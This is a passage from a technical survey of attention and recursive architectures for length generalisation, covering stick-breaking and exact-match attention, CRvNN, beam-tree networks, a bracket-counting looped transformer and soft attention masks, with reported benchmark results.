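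Letting each token choose between absolute and relative positions also fixed the problem with the backward order, but Csordás and colleagues considered this remedy too specific to the task, and nearest-match attention was easier to train. The difference was larger on nested problems: with the gate, nearest-match attention scored 98% on arithmetic, against 80% for the switchable positions, whose results also varied widely from run to run. It reached this score in 50,000 training steps, while most of the other models took about 200,000 to converge.

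Nearest-match attention without the gate did little better than guessing on table lookup. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this model had 11 layers and the router had 14, and depth matters a great deal here. The researchers could not get deeper models to train well without a gate. When they reduced the router to 10 layers, its accuracy fell to 75% forward and 62% backward, and with 8 layers it was below 25% in both orders. Both shallower routers were still perfect on chains of the training length.

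A further experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the copy gate from that of depth. It used adaptive computation time, which lets each column stop at a learned step and output a blend of its states up to that point. This made it possible to train 14-layer models without the gate. After twice the usual amount of training, nearest-match attention reached 97% in forward order but only 45% in backward order. Depth and longer training can therefore replace the gate in the easier forward case, but no transformer without the gate solved the backward order, where a column has to wait before it starts and stopping early doesn't help.

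Neither of the router's two new parts, the gate and nearest-match attention, was enough alone on table lookup. The gate also worked with switchable positions, however, so it did not specifically need nearest-match attention. The researchers did not report results for nearest-match attention without the gate on arithmetic or ListOps.

They measured the depth of each ListOps problem only along the branches that its operations select, and balanced the data by this measure. Counting every nested list would overstate the depth of some problems. In [MAX 9 [MIN 2 5]], for example, the answer is 9 whatever the inner list contains, so a model could ignore that list and still be right.

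The router's designers matched its depth to the problem. They multiplied the length of the longest path through the problem by the number of layers per operation, then added a few spare layers. ListOps took two layers per operation, one for the arguments to attend to their operator and one to write the result back, so they trained the model with 20 layers and tested it with 24. Extra layers did no harm, but the method still requires knowing roughly how deep the test problems are. The researchers also tuned the gated models on problems slightly deeper than the training ones, such as arithmetic with six levels. The tests therefore require somewhat less generalisation than the increase from five levels to eight suggests.

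In the inspected examples, the gates opened from the innermost operations outwards, although pictures of the gates alone don't prove how the model reaches its answers. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea later retested the router on ListOps sequences far longer than the original limit of 50 tokens.

### From the router to language models

A language model that writes from left to right can look in only one direction, so the rule becomes simpler:

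$$A_{ij} = P_{ij} \prod_{j < k < i} (1 - P_{ik}), \qquad j < i$$

In *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024) tested this version in models with up to 28.6 billion parameters. The name comes from imagining a stick of length 1. Each token before token $i$, starting with the nearest, breaks off a share of what is left.

The same weights result from going through the text forwards with a running memory. Each token overwrites a fraction $P_{ij}$ of the memory with its own value, so a strong match wipes out most of what came before. A rewritten form of the equation shows how distance enters:

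$$A_{ij} = \exp\Big(s_{ij} - \sum_{k=j}^{i-1} \log(1 + e^{s_{ik}})\Big)$$

Every token from $j$ onwards subtracts a penalty, which is about 0.007 for a score of −5 and about 5 for a score of 5. Some position methods, such as ALiBi, subtract a fixed amount for each token of distance. Under stick-breaking, a long stretch of irrelevant text adds fairly little to the total penalty, but a single good match in between adds a lot. Because stick-breaking already puts the tokens in order, the model needs no separate position encoding.

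The weights may also add up to less than 1, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. If nothing matches, the head's output is close to zero.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the preference for recent matches with a recall task in which variables change their values. If the input sets E to 3 and later to 2, the right answer for E is 2. In two-layer models tested on sequences of 768 tokens, softmax attention with rotary positions handled up to 128 variable-value pairs, while stick-breaking attention handled 192, the largest number tested. In a smaller example, a softmax head retrieved an outdated value of E, while the stick-breaking head retrieved the latest one.

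The task suits the design almost perfectly, so success on it is weak evidence of how well the design handles ordinary text. To test that, the researchers trained models with about 350 million parameters, most with a context of 2,048 tokens, on 15 billion tokens. They measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The stick-breaking model's predictions kept improving as the context grew, including at 16,384 tokens, eight times the training length. Models with rotary positions made worse predictions beyond the training length, even with a common rescaling of the positions.

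Better prediction doesn't prove that a model uses distant text. The predictions of a softmax model restricted to a window of 1,024 tokens also improved up to a context of about 8,192 tokens and then held steady. A strong preference for recent tokens can keep predictions from getting worse at unfamiliar lengths because the model uses little of the distant text.

The RULER benchmark tests the use of distant text more directly, by having a model retrieve facts from long inputs or follow chains of variable assignments. Tan and colleagues used it to compare a stick-breaking model with a softmax model, each with 1 billion parameters and a training context of 4,096 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the stick-breaking model still retrieved hidden facts well, while the softmax model's performance had dropped sharply. The softmax model tracked variables poorly even at the training length.

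### Ordinary benchmarks and speed

Tan and colleagues tested whether stick-breaking attention, which helps with recall, makes a language model worse at other tasks. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same data, which contained more than a trillion tokens. On eight tests of science questions, common sense and reading, the stick-breaking models averaged 59.5% against 58.8% for their counterparts at 1 billion parameters, and 64.1% against 63.3% at 3 billion. They also had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, at 13.4 against 13.8 and 10.8 against 11.3. Accuracy differences below one percentage point are too small to support a strong conclusion, but they do rule out a large loss.

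The gap was wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With five solved examples in the prompt, the larger stick-breaking model scored 52.9% and its softmax counterpart 49.1%. The researchers had expected an advantage here because nearest-match attention should be less prone to distraction by the examples. But the gap was slightly larger without examples, 50.8% against 46.1%, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stick-breaking was behind with five examples, at 42.3% against 44.1%, but ahead with eight, at 49.7% against 44.2%.

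The largest models in the study were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. At 28.6 billion parameters, the stick-breaking version averaged 69.6% over eight tests and the softmax version 68.6%. This comparison is less direct because the researchers also gave the stick-breaking model a learned vector that receives any leftover weight and rescaled the output of each of its heads.

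Stick-breaking attention is slower to train than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of softmax attention. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a model in the 1-billion-parameter class processed 21 billion tokens a day in training, 29% fewer than the 29.5 billion with FlashAttention-2. The program is harder to run in parallel because it has to work through the tokens in a fixed order, from near to far when it computes the output and in reverse when it computes the training signal. But this order also lets the program stop once the weights add up to 1, which made the model 9.3% faster in a test with contexts of 16,000 tokens.

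### Independent tests on plans and long texts

Planning is a natural test because whether a fact is true often depends on the last action that changed it. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) used STRIPS, a standard way to describe planning problems in which each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. For example, to decide whether a car can board a ferry that has room for only one, a model needs to find only the most recent loading or unloading.

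The models read sequences of actions and had to classify each action as possible or impossible at that point, without seeing the states in between. Training used 100,000 sequences of up to 50 actions and testing used sequences of up to 200, except in a maze task, where the limits were 200 and 400. A sequence counted as correct only if every classification in it was right.

The stick-breaking transformer got between 95.8% and 99.9% of the longer sequences right on five kinds of problem, including stacking blocks and delivering parcels. Softmax transformers got 23.7% to 51.0% right with absolute positions and 36.3% to 57.8% with rotary ones, although all of them were nearly perfect on the training data.

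The softmax models had nevertheless learned the rules of each problem. Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted lists of preconditions and effects from the trained networks by querying them after each action about which facts were now true. On short sequences, even the softmax models yielded rules that let a standard planning program solve nearly every test problem. On long sequences, the rules from the softmax models were mostly useless, while those from the stick-breaking model remained accurate. This suggests that the softmax models had learned what the actions do but failed to find the right earlier action in a long sequence.

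The same study also shows that building in too much structure can make a model harder to train. Its STRIPS Transformer also uses nearest-match attention, but has a single layer and reserves one attention head for each fact. The model's parameters directly represent preconditions and effects, and the researchers prove that with the right values it classifies every sequence correctly. Yet it needed more data than the less specialised transformer, varied more between runs, sometimes failed even on its training sequences and did worse overall.

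Results on long texts are more modest. Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, trained a small stick-breaking model on contexts of about 1,000 tokens and tested it on three RULER tasks. Its average score started low but declined slowly, from 45.4% at 4,000 tokens to 43.3% at 32,000 and 27.3% at 128,000. A softmax model trained on 4,000-token contexts scored 85.0% at that length but zero at 32,000, even with a method for stretching its position encoding.

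The best model in the study, which selects a few chunks of text to read, scored 85.7% at a length of 128,000 tokens after training at 4,000. The same design trained at about 1,000 tokens scored only 12.1% at 128,000, less than half the stick-breaking model's score. The comparison therefore reflects training length as much as the type of attention.

The chunk-selecting model also uses the stick-breaking formula to divide weight among the chunks it has chosen. But it assigns the shares in order of score rather than distance, so the best match gets its share first even if it is the farthest away.

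### Reading only the latest exact match

If every match probability is either 0 or 1, nearest-match attention returns only the value of the most recent match. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) builds a language model on this limiting case. Each entry of a query or key becomes either +1 or −1, and the head returns the value of the most recent earlier token whose key is identical to the query, or zero if there is none.

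A head of this kind works like a dictionary in a computer program. Writing under an existing key overwrites the old value, and a lookup takes about the same time however long the text is. With 64 entries per key there are $2^{64}$ possible keys, so the memory can keep growing. It can also be stored in a computer's main memory, which is less scarce than the graphics processor's memory. In Brösamle's speed tests, the time per generated token stayed constant until the dictionary was nearly full, whereas with softmax attention it grew with the length of the text.

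All-or-nothing choices give gradient-based training no slope to follow. Brösamle therefore trains with stick-breaking attention and gradually hardens it, using the match probability

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(q_i \cdot k_j - c)\big)$$

For vectors of 64 entries, each +1 or −1, an exact match scores 64 and a match with one wrong entry scores 62. Training raises the threshold $c$ from 0 to 63, so that only exact matches score above it, and then raises the sharpness $\alpha$ from 1/8 to 10. By the end, an exact match has a probability of 0.99995, and a match with one wrong entry has a probability of 0.00005. Rounding the queries and keys also has no useful slope, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth curve for that step.

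Brösamle tested the method on a recall task in which the model reads pairs of tokens and must then produce the second token of each pair when given the first. With this method, a two-layer model trained on only 8 pairs was almost perfect on 4,096. Ordinary stick-breaking attention with the same training worked for a few hundred pairs, but its accuracy was at most 23% on 4,096. The cause was the leakage described above, in which thousands of poor matches each take a small share of the weight. When Brösamle set every match probability below 0.1 to zero at test time, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%, which shows that the model had already learned to find the right token.

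The exact version is less successful on natural language. Brösamle trained models with 29 million to 834 million parameters on educational web text. Those with at least 77 million parameters predicted text only as well as softmax models with 55 to 57% as many. A 77-million-parameter model with ordinary stick-breaking attention predicted text slightly better than softmax, so the weaker performance seems to come from the restriction to exact matches, the difficulty of training under it, or both, rather than from nearest-match attention itself.

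Training shows several signs of trouble. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text improved its predictions overall but made it worse at recalling rare phrases from earlier in a document. Training still compares every pair of tokens, so the method reduces the number of comparisons only once the model is in use.

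For recall over long distances, gated DeltaNet is the more relevant comparison. It is also fast on long texts, because it compresses all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. Brösamle measured how much an earlier occurrence of a rare two-token phrase helped each model predict the second token when the phrase came up again. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence reduced the prediction error by 2.1 nats (a unit of log probability) in the exact-match model and by 0.7 nats in gated DeltaNet. At short distances, gated DeltaNet predicted these tokens better than the exact-match model, and softmax attention beat both.

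The exact-match model could also find a number hidden among repetitions of the same sentence, in principle at any length. After a few repetitions, the model writes the same values under the same keys, so the dictionary stops changing. Varied text keeps changing the dictionary, and the model rarely produced the right answer on RULER's harder tasks.

Brösamle also proves that reading one token at a time need not limit what a model can compute, provided it can write out intermediate steps. With those steps, an exact-match transformer can simulate a word-RAM, a standard idealised computer with numbered memory cells. The number of tokens it writes is proportional to the program's running time and to the number of bits in a memory cell. Conversely, a word-RAM can run the transformer using an amount of computation per token that doesn't depend on the length of the text. These results are for hand-built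 weights, and the experiments suggest that training is still far from making full use of what the architecture can compute.

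## How can attention be made to follow a tree?

A nested expression forms a tree. In [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]], the MAX list is a branch of the MED list and can be evaluated without anything outside it. The Neural Data Router can learn to work from the innermost lists outwards, but its attention still lets a token take information from a match in any branch. Two other designs move information along the branches of a tree. The continuous recursive network (CRvNN) has to find the tree by itself, while a very small transformer published by IBM researchers in September 2026 finds it by counting brackets.

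### Merging neighbours

A recursive neural network builds a tree from the bottom up. A small network called the cell takes the states of two neighbours and returns one state that represents both. After enough merges, a single state represents the whole sequence. A recurrent network is the special case in which each new token merges with everything before it.

Early recursive networks needed a person or a parsing program to supply the tree. Learning the tree is hard with gradient-based training because each merge is an all-or-nothing choice, like Brösamle's exact matches.

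Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, made the choice gradual. In CRvNN, each position $j$ has an existence probability $e_j$, which starts at 1, and a merge probability $c_j$, which a small network computes afresh at each step from the surrounding states. To merge, position $j$ sends its state to the next surviving position on its right and then fades out:

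$$e_j' = e_j\,(1 - c_j)$$

On the receiving side, position $i$ retrieves the state $h$ of its nearest surviving left neighbour and that neighbour's merge probability $c$. With $f$ for the cell and $r_i$ for the old state, the new state is

$$r_i' = c\, f(h, r_i) + (1 - c)\, r_i$$

If $c$ is close to 0, the position keeps its old state, so the formula also does the work of a copy gate.

The sentence "the old man saw a dog" shows the order of events when every probability is 0 or 1. An arrow marks a position that passes its content to the right and disappears.

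| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the | old | man | saw | a | dog |
| Step 1 | the | → | old man | saw | → | a dog |
| Step 2 | → | | the old man | → | | saw a dog |
| Step 3 | | | → | | | the old man saw a dog |

In step 2, position 3 receives "the" from position 1, because position 2 no longer exists. The five merges take three steps, since separate branches can merge at the same time. The last position never sends its state away. The network stops once the existence probability of every other position drops below a small threshold, so the number of steps can adapt to the depth of the tree.

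Two neighbours must not merge to the right at the same moment, or the state of one would arrive at a position that is about to disappear. CRvNN discourages this by making neighbours compete. If $u_i$ is the merge score of position $i$, and $u_{\text{left}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the scores of its surviving neighbours, then

$$c_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_{\text{left}}} + e^{u_{\text{right}}} + 1}$$

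A position with a score of 5 has a merge probability of about 0.99 if both neighbours have very low scores, but only 0.33 if they also score 5. Without this competition between neighbours, average accuracy on ListOps fell from 99.6% to 90.8% and varied widely between runs. The same cell reading strictly from left to right, with no tree, reached 83.4% accuracy.

After training on ListOps sequences of up to 100 tokens, CRvNN correctly answered 96.8% of sequences with 900 to 1,000 tokens. Training used the answers but no information about the correct trees.

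### A masked form of nearest-match attention

When existence probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no single position is the nearest survivor. CRvNN then retrieves a weighted average, in which position $j$ has the weight

$$A_{ij} = e_j \prod_{j < k < i} (1 - e_k), \qquad j < i$$

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea pointed out in 2024 that this is the formula for nearest-match attention with two changes. The existence probability $e_j$ replaces the match probability $P_{ij}$, and a mask hides everything to the right of position $i$.

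Replacing match probabilities with existence probabilities makes CRvNN less flexible than the router. A match probability depends on both tokens, so different tokens in the router can use different criteria to select what they attend to. An existence probability is the same for every position attending to its left, and all of them use the same criterion, which is to select the nearest position that still exists. The router can also run several attention heads in parallel, while CRvNN has only one.

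The equivalence is exact for only one of the two retrieval rules in the 2021 paper, the product formula. The paper's main results come from the other rule, which adds up existence probabilities from the nearest position outwards and cuts off everything beyond a total of 1. The two rules agree when all probabilities are 0 or 1. The product formula did slightly worse on a logic task.

### CRvNN and the router on long problems

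In the 2024 paper, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also compared the two designs by training both, along with a fairly standard transformer, on a million ListOps problems within the limits given earlier (100 tokens, six levels, five arguments per list). They had created this data set, ListOps-DG2, after the router struggled to learn from 100,000 problems. The router had 20 layers in training and 24 or 48 in testing. The table gives the median percentage accuracy of three runs.

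| Test problems | Transformer | Router, 24 layers | Router, 48 layers | CRvNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 levels, up to 100 tokens | 63.24 | 95.1 | 91.25 | 100 |
| 200–300 tokens | 19 | 33.25 | 28.6 | 99.9 |
| 500–600 tokens | 11.15 | 25.6 | 15.95 | 99.8 |
| 900–1,000 tokens | 10.1 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 99.4 |
| 10 arguments per list | 19.2 | 67.75 | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| 15 arguments per list | 15.75 | 55.55 | 61.19 | 46.05 |

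The first row matches Csordás and colleagues' finding, since the router handled a few more levels than it had trained on. But it got fewer than one in five of the longest problems right, compared with about one in ten for guessing among ten digits.

The deepest of these problems have up to 20 levels and need about 40 layers at two layers per operation, so 24 may be too few. But a shortage of layers can't fully explain the low accuracy, because it was even lower with 48 layers.

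Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that permanent deletion helps CRvNN. After the router evaluates an inner list, the old digits and brackets stay in their columns, and every later layer must ignore them. In an input of 1,000 tokens, most columns eventually hold these leftovers. CRvNN removes them and works on an ever shorter sequence. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in their cells, gates and stopping rules, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

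Deletion also limits which problems CRvNN suits. It merges only neighbouring stretches of the sequence, and a merged state is no longer available separately. This works for a nested list, where each result is used once, but not for a program that defines a variable once and uses it in two distant places. The router's attention could in principle handle both.

The results were similar on a task of classifying the logical relation between two formulas. After training on formulas with up to six operators, CRvNN scored 92.15% on formulas with 12, the router 73.85% and the transformer 52.29%.

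Lists with more arguments than in training are the exception in the table. On lists with 15 arguments, the router did better than CRvNN and the extra layers helped.

### Keeping several possible trees

CRvNN blends different possible merges together. A beam-tree network instead keeps several definite trees and compares them. It builds on a simpler method that repeatedly scores every pair of neighbours and merges the pair with the highest score. That method can't undo a wrong merge, such as joining 2 and the first 4 into a sum in 2 + 4 × 4.

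The network in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) keeps five partial trees at a time. At each step, it extends every tree with that tree's five most promising next merges, then keeps the five candidates with the highest total scores out of up to 25. It averages the five final states using weights that depend on the scores, so training can raise the scores of trees that lead to right answers.

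On ListOps problems of 900 to 1,000 tokens, this increased accuracy from 37.9% with the simpler method to 86.7%. The same cell scored 37.5% with random trees and 35.7% with balanced ones, so high accuracy on this task depends on the choice of tree. With 100,000 training problems of up to six levels, the beam-tree network reached 99.9% on the long problems, compared with 98.9% for CRvNN.

On lists with 15 arguments in that experiment, the beam-tree network scored 72.05% and CRvNN scored 43.4%. A recursive network given the correct trees scored only 77.1%, so finding the tree is not the only difficulty. A likely reason is that a cell with two inputs has to process a list one merge at a time and store enough information to compute the answer. To find a median, it has to store nearly all the numbers, and in training it never had to store more than five.

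Tree building can take a lot of memory. For a single ListOps problem of 900 to 1,000 tokens, CRvNN without early stopping needed 42.8 gigabytes and the original beam-tree network needed 27.3. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) reduced the beam-tree network's memory use to 2.8 gigabytes. The original network ran the full cell on every pair of neighbours to score them. The newer version scores pairs with a smaller network that reads only the first 64 numbers of each state, then runs the full cell only on the chosen pair. Accuracy did not fall. It averaged 99.3% on problems of 900 to 1,000 tokens and 79.6% on lists with 15 arguments, about the same as with the correct trees.

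*Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) also reduces the number of steps. The method cuts the sequence into chunks of $k$ tokens, runs a beam-tree network inside each chunk, and repeats the process on the shorter sequence of results. The depth is at most about $k \log_k n$ for $n$ tokens. With chunks of 10, a sequence of 1,000 tokens needs at most about 30 merges in a row, compared with up to 999 for an unrestricted tree. However, the chunk boundaries ignore the brackets and may cut through a list. The best version still reached at least 90% accuracy in tests of length generalisation on ListOps, though it was somewhat less accurate than the full beam-tree network.

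The choice of tree matters much less on ordinary language than on ListOps, where random trees fail badly. In the MNLI test, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, the beam-tree network scored 71.6% on MNLI, while CRvNN and a network with random trees both scored 72.2%. MNLI therefore gives little evidence that the learned trees help.

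A learned tree can also serve as an attention mask. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea had the beam-tree network build its trees, then let each word attend only to itself and the phrases that contain it. In the example above, "old" could receive information from "old man", "the old man" and the whole sentence, but not directly from "dog". Further attention layers without this mask then compared the two sentences. On MNLI, the combination scored 76.5%, against 76.4% for attention without a tree. On versions of the test with irrelevant text added, it scored about two percentage points higher, roughly the variation between runs.

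### Finding the innermost brackets

If every operation has its own brackets, the brackets show the tree, so a model doesn't need to search for it. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped transformer with a single layer. On each pass through that layer, the model finds the innermost brackets and replaces each bracketed expression with its value, which removes one level of nesting.

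In the formula ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬0)), 1 stands for true, 0 for false, ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The model counts brackets from left to right, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing one. It also counts from right to left with the signs reversed.

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | ∨ | 0 | ) | ∧ | ( | ¬ | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
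| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The count from the left has already dropped at a closing bracket, and the count from the right has already dropped at an opening one, so taking the larger count at each position includes both brackets. The highest value here is 2, and the positions with that value form two unbroken groups, (1 ∨ 0) and (¬0).

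Attention now runs separately inside each group. Values can send information to an operator, and the operator can keep its own symbol, but all other links are blocked. There is no softmax, so the position of ∨ receives a plain sum, which encodes that the group contains one 1, one 0 and one ∨. Dispersion can't occur, because the weights don't have to add up to 1 and no token outside the group takes part.

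A small feedforward network then looks up the value for each note. The Boolean task needs only eight entries: three for "and", three for "or" and two for "not". The positions of ∨ and ¬ both become 1, and everything else in the two groups becomes blank. A gate passes the outer brackets and the ∧ through unchanged.

Without the blanks, the sequence is now (1 ∧ 1). The highest count is 1, the whole expression forms one group, and the second pass replaces it with 1. No brackets remain, so the model stops with the answer "true".

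The model processes deeper branches before shallower ones. In ((¬(1 ∨ 0)) ∧ (¬0)), the first pass handles only (1 ∨ 0), because (¬0) lies one level higher. The number of passes still equals the depth of the expression, and the computation in each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

In ListOps, two lists can be adjacent with nothing between their brackets to separate the groups, so the researchers add a blank token after each closing bracket.

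### What training has to find

Ito and colleagues proved that, with suitable hand-set weights, the model is correct on Boolean expressions of any depth. They then trained models from random starting weights on three tasks: Boolean expressions (280 parameters), arithmetic in which only the last digit counts (924 parameters), and ListOps with at most three arguments per list (4,416 parameters).

Much of the procedure is built in before training. The program adds up the bracket counts, finds the maximum, forms the groups and applies the gate. Training determines which symbols count as +1, −1 or 0, which kinds of token may exchange information, and the entries of the lookup table. The training targets also help by specifying which position should hold the final answer and that every other position should be blank. The number of passes in training matches the known depth of each problem.

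The model rounds its bracket values, its attention weights and its output symbols, and training ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. A smoother method was much less stable and did not reliably reach an exact solution.

All training problems had one or two levels. On all three tasks, the trained models then correctly answered all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30. The longest problem, in ListOps, had 41,389 tokens. Training reached an exact solution in all ten runs on arithmetic and in nine of ten on each of the other two tasks.

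Each pass ends in exact symbols, so small errors can't build up, and a model that has learned to remove one level exactly can repeat the step as often as necessary. Perfect accuracy at depth 30 is therefore less surprising than it looks. It is more interesting that models learned an exact step in 28 of 30 training runs, given so much built-in structure.

### How much the training depth matters

To test whether the brackets alone make these tasks easy, Ito and colleagues also trained looped transformers with softmax attention on the same one-level and two-level problems, using three position encodings. In testing, these models received the true depth and ran that many loops.

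| Task (accuracy from guessing) | Looped softmax models, depth 3 | Looped softmax models, depth 10 | Bracket-counting model, both depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (10%) | 10–23% | 0–5% | 100% |
| Boolean (50%) | 50–61% | 12–48% | 100% |
| ListOps (10%) | 37–43% | 7–12% | 100% |

These figures include only runs that reached at least 95% on both training depths. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one of the five runs for each position encoding did so, so each of those results comes from a single run. The other runs hadn't finished learning when training stopped. The Boolean comparison is stronger because 13 of the 15 runs fitted the training problems, and none of the position encodings generalised.

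Two levels of nesting also give a general-purpose model little evidence about deeper ones, because many rules that fit both levels differ on the third. A looped model trained on more depths can do much better, even without a tree mask. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* reports that its looped transformer, trained on Boolean expressions with one to eight levels, was still more than 90% accurate at 14 levels. That model had rotary positions, which favour nearby tokens without blocking distant ones, and a gate that favours keeping the old state. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of loops and didn't fall when it ran more loops than it needed, up to the 24 tested.

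CRvNN's accuracy also depends on training depth. After training on one and two levels of the simplified ListOps task, CRvNN scored 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10, although it had over 100 times as many parameters as the bracket-counting model. The near-perfect results in the 2024 comparison came from training on up to six levels.

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) provide an intermediate case in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. They trained several models on ListOps problems with up to three levels and 40 tokens. The network from *Recursion in Recursion* averaged 89.9% on tests with up to three levels but only 48.1% on tests with up to five. The deeper tests also included longer sequences, so depth may not account for the whole drop. A plain balanced tree, which ignores the structure of the problem, scored 84.1% and 49.6% on the same tests. Searching for a tree therefore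 helped at the training depth but not beyond it.

### Where the bracket-counting model stops working

Its attention adds up the contents of a group and discards their order. This is harmless for "and", addition or a maximum, but 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 would look the same. Subtraction would need a way to mark which number comes first.

The limit of three arguments is also important because it keeps the number of possible notes small. If order doesn't matter, four ListOps operators with two or three digits each give 1,100 different notes, and the researchers could include all of them in training. A list of 15 digits can have about 1.3 million different contents for each operator. A designer could split a long maximum into maxima of two numbers by adding levels, but the medians of smaller groups don't in general give the median of the whole list. The perfect scores on ListOps therefore don't show whether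 the method can handle longer lists, on which the router and CRvNN had trouble.

Long addition doesn't fit the design either. In 999 + 1, the carry from the last column changes every column to its left, so a model can't treat the columns as separate expressions and work them out in parallel. Ito and colleagues suggest that a different routing rule or an explicit representation of the carries might solve this, but they have tested neither.

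The bracket-counting model's most restrictive requirement is that its input must contain brackets. Given 2 + 4 × 4, it cannot choose between (2 + 4) × 4 and 2 + (4 × 4). Ordinary sentences pose the same difficulty, since their grammatical structure is rarely marked and many have more than one possible tree. CRvNN also sees brackets in ListOps, but it has to learn from the answers alone how they affect the order of merges, and it can run on text that has none.

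## What does a mask supplied by the designer gain and cost?

Ito and colleagues' model uses the brackets in each input to determine which tokens may exchange information. A designer who knows which links between tokens a task needs can write them into a mask instead. Such masks have greatly improved results on small logical and arithmetic tasks, although some of the improvement may come from the designer's knowledge of the answer.

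### Hard and soft masks

Hard and soft masks both add an entry $B_{ij}$ to each attention score before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} + B_{im}}}$$

In a hard mask, $B_{ij}$ is 0 for an open link and minus infinity for a closed one. Training can't reopen a closed link, because the link's attention weight is exactly zero and so it receives no gradient.

The soft mask of Ma and colleagues adds $B_{ij} = \log \sigma(M_{ij})$ to the score $s_{ij}$, which multiplies $e^{s_{ij}}$ by $\sigma(M_{ij})$. The designer starts open links at $M = +c$ and closed links at $M = -c$. Because $\sigma(c)/\sigma(-c) = e^c$, an open link starts with $e^c$ times the weight of a closed link with the same score.

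The researchers varied this starting strength on three tasks with 15-bit strings. One was the two-bit parity task described earlier, and another was to find the majority among the first three bits. The third, the cyclic task, treats the string as a ring, multiplies each group of three neighbouring bits (written as +1 and −1) and adds up the products. The table's second column gives the weight that initially leaks through closed links if a token may attend to two of the 15 tokens and all scores are equal. The other columns give the average percentage accuracy on withheld cases after training.

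| Starting values | Initial leak | Parity | Majority | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 71% | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| ±5 | 4% | 0 | 90 | 92 |
| ±10 | 0.03% | 59 | 100 | 97 |
| ±20 | about 0.000001% | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At ±5, an open link starts with 148 times the weight of a closed one, yet the model gets every withheld parity case wrong. The learned scores can probably offset a difference of that size. At ±20, the setting that works best, the ratio is about 485 million, so the soft mask is almost a hard one when training begins.

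### Gains on logic and arithmetic

With the strongest mask, accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on the withheld parity cases, from 4% to 99% on the cyclic task and from 60% to 100% on majority. The 0% on parity is the result of the minimum-degree rule.

On a fourth task, a weighted sum of three two-bit products, the mask reduced the average squared error on withheld cases from 15.0 to 5.4. That was still far above the error of about 0.0003 on the kinds of input used in training, so the model had not found the right rule.

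Ma and colleagues also tested how many examples a model needs to learn arithmetic on three-digit numbers, which form a million pairs if leading zeros are allowed. For addition, the mask linked digits in the same column. For multiplication, it linked the digits combined in the partial products of long multiplication.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary transformer | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
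| Multiplication | 30,000 (3%) | 6.5% | 77.5% |
| Addition | 4,000 (0.4%) | 1.0% | 60.4% |

These figures count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. The addition result had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over five runs. The ordinary transformers also improved with more examples, so here the mask partly replaces data.

A table with one entry per pair of positions fits only one input length. In another version, a small network computes each entry from the two positions and the distance between them. One such model, trained on two-, three- and four-digit multiplication, got between 93% and almost 100% of the answers right at each length, while an ordinary transformer got between 0.1% and 12%. Both were trained on all three lengths, so the comparison doesn't test whether either model generalises to new lengths.

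### Why the same pattern fades from queries and keys

A designer can also start attention with the desired pattern without a mask, by choosing suitable starting weights for the queries and keys. Ma and colleagues tried two ways of computing such weights. Both left accuracy on withheld parity cases at 0%, and neither raised multiplication above 10% or addition above 2.1%. One reached 59% on the withheld cyclic cases, but its results varied widely between runs.

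On parity, both approaches started with attention equally close to the desired pattern, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of about 0.0007. After ten passes through the training data, the patterns stored in queries and keys had drifted from their starting point by about 2.9. The masked pattern had drifted by less than 0.01, and by 0.05 at the end of training.

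Where the attention pattern is stored explains much of this. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, which the model computes from token states using matrices shared by all tokens. When training adjusts these matrices to improve the score for one pair of tokens, it also changes many other scores, as does any change to the states in earlier layers. A mask entry, by contrast, applies to a single pair of positions and doesn't depend on the tokens' content.

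The gradients also differ. For one token's attention, the effect of mask entry $M_j$ on weight $\alpha_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial M_j} = \alpha_i(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_j)\,\sigma(-M_j)$$

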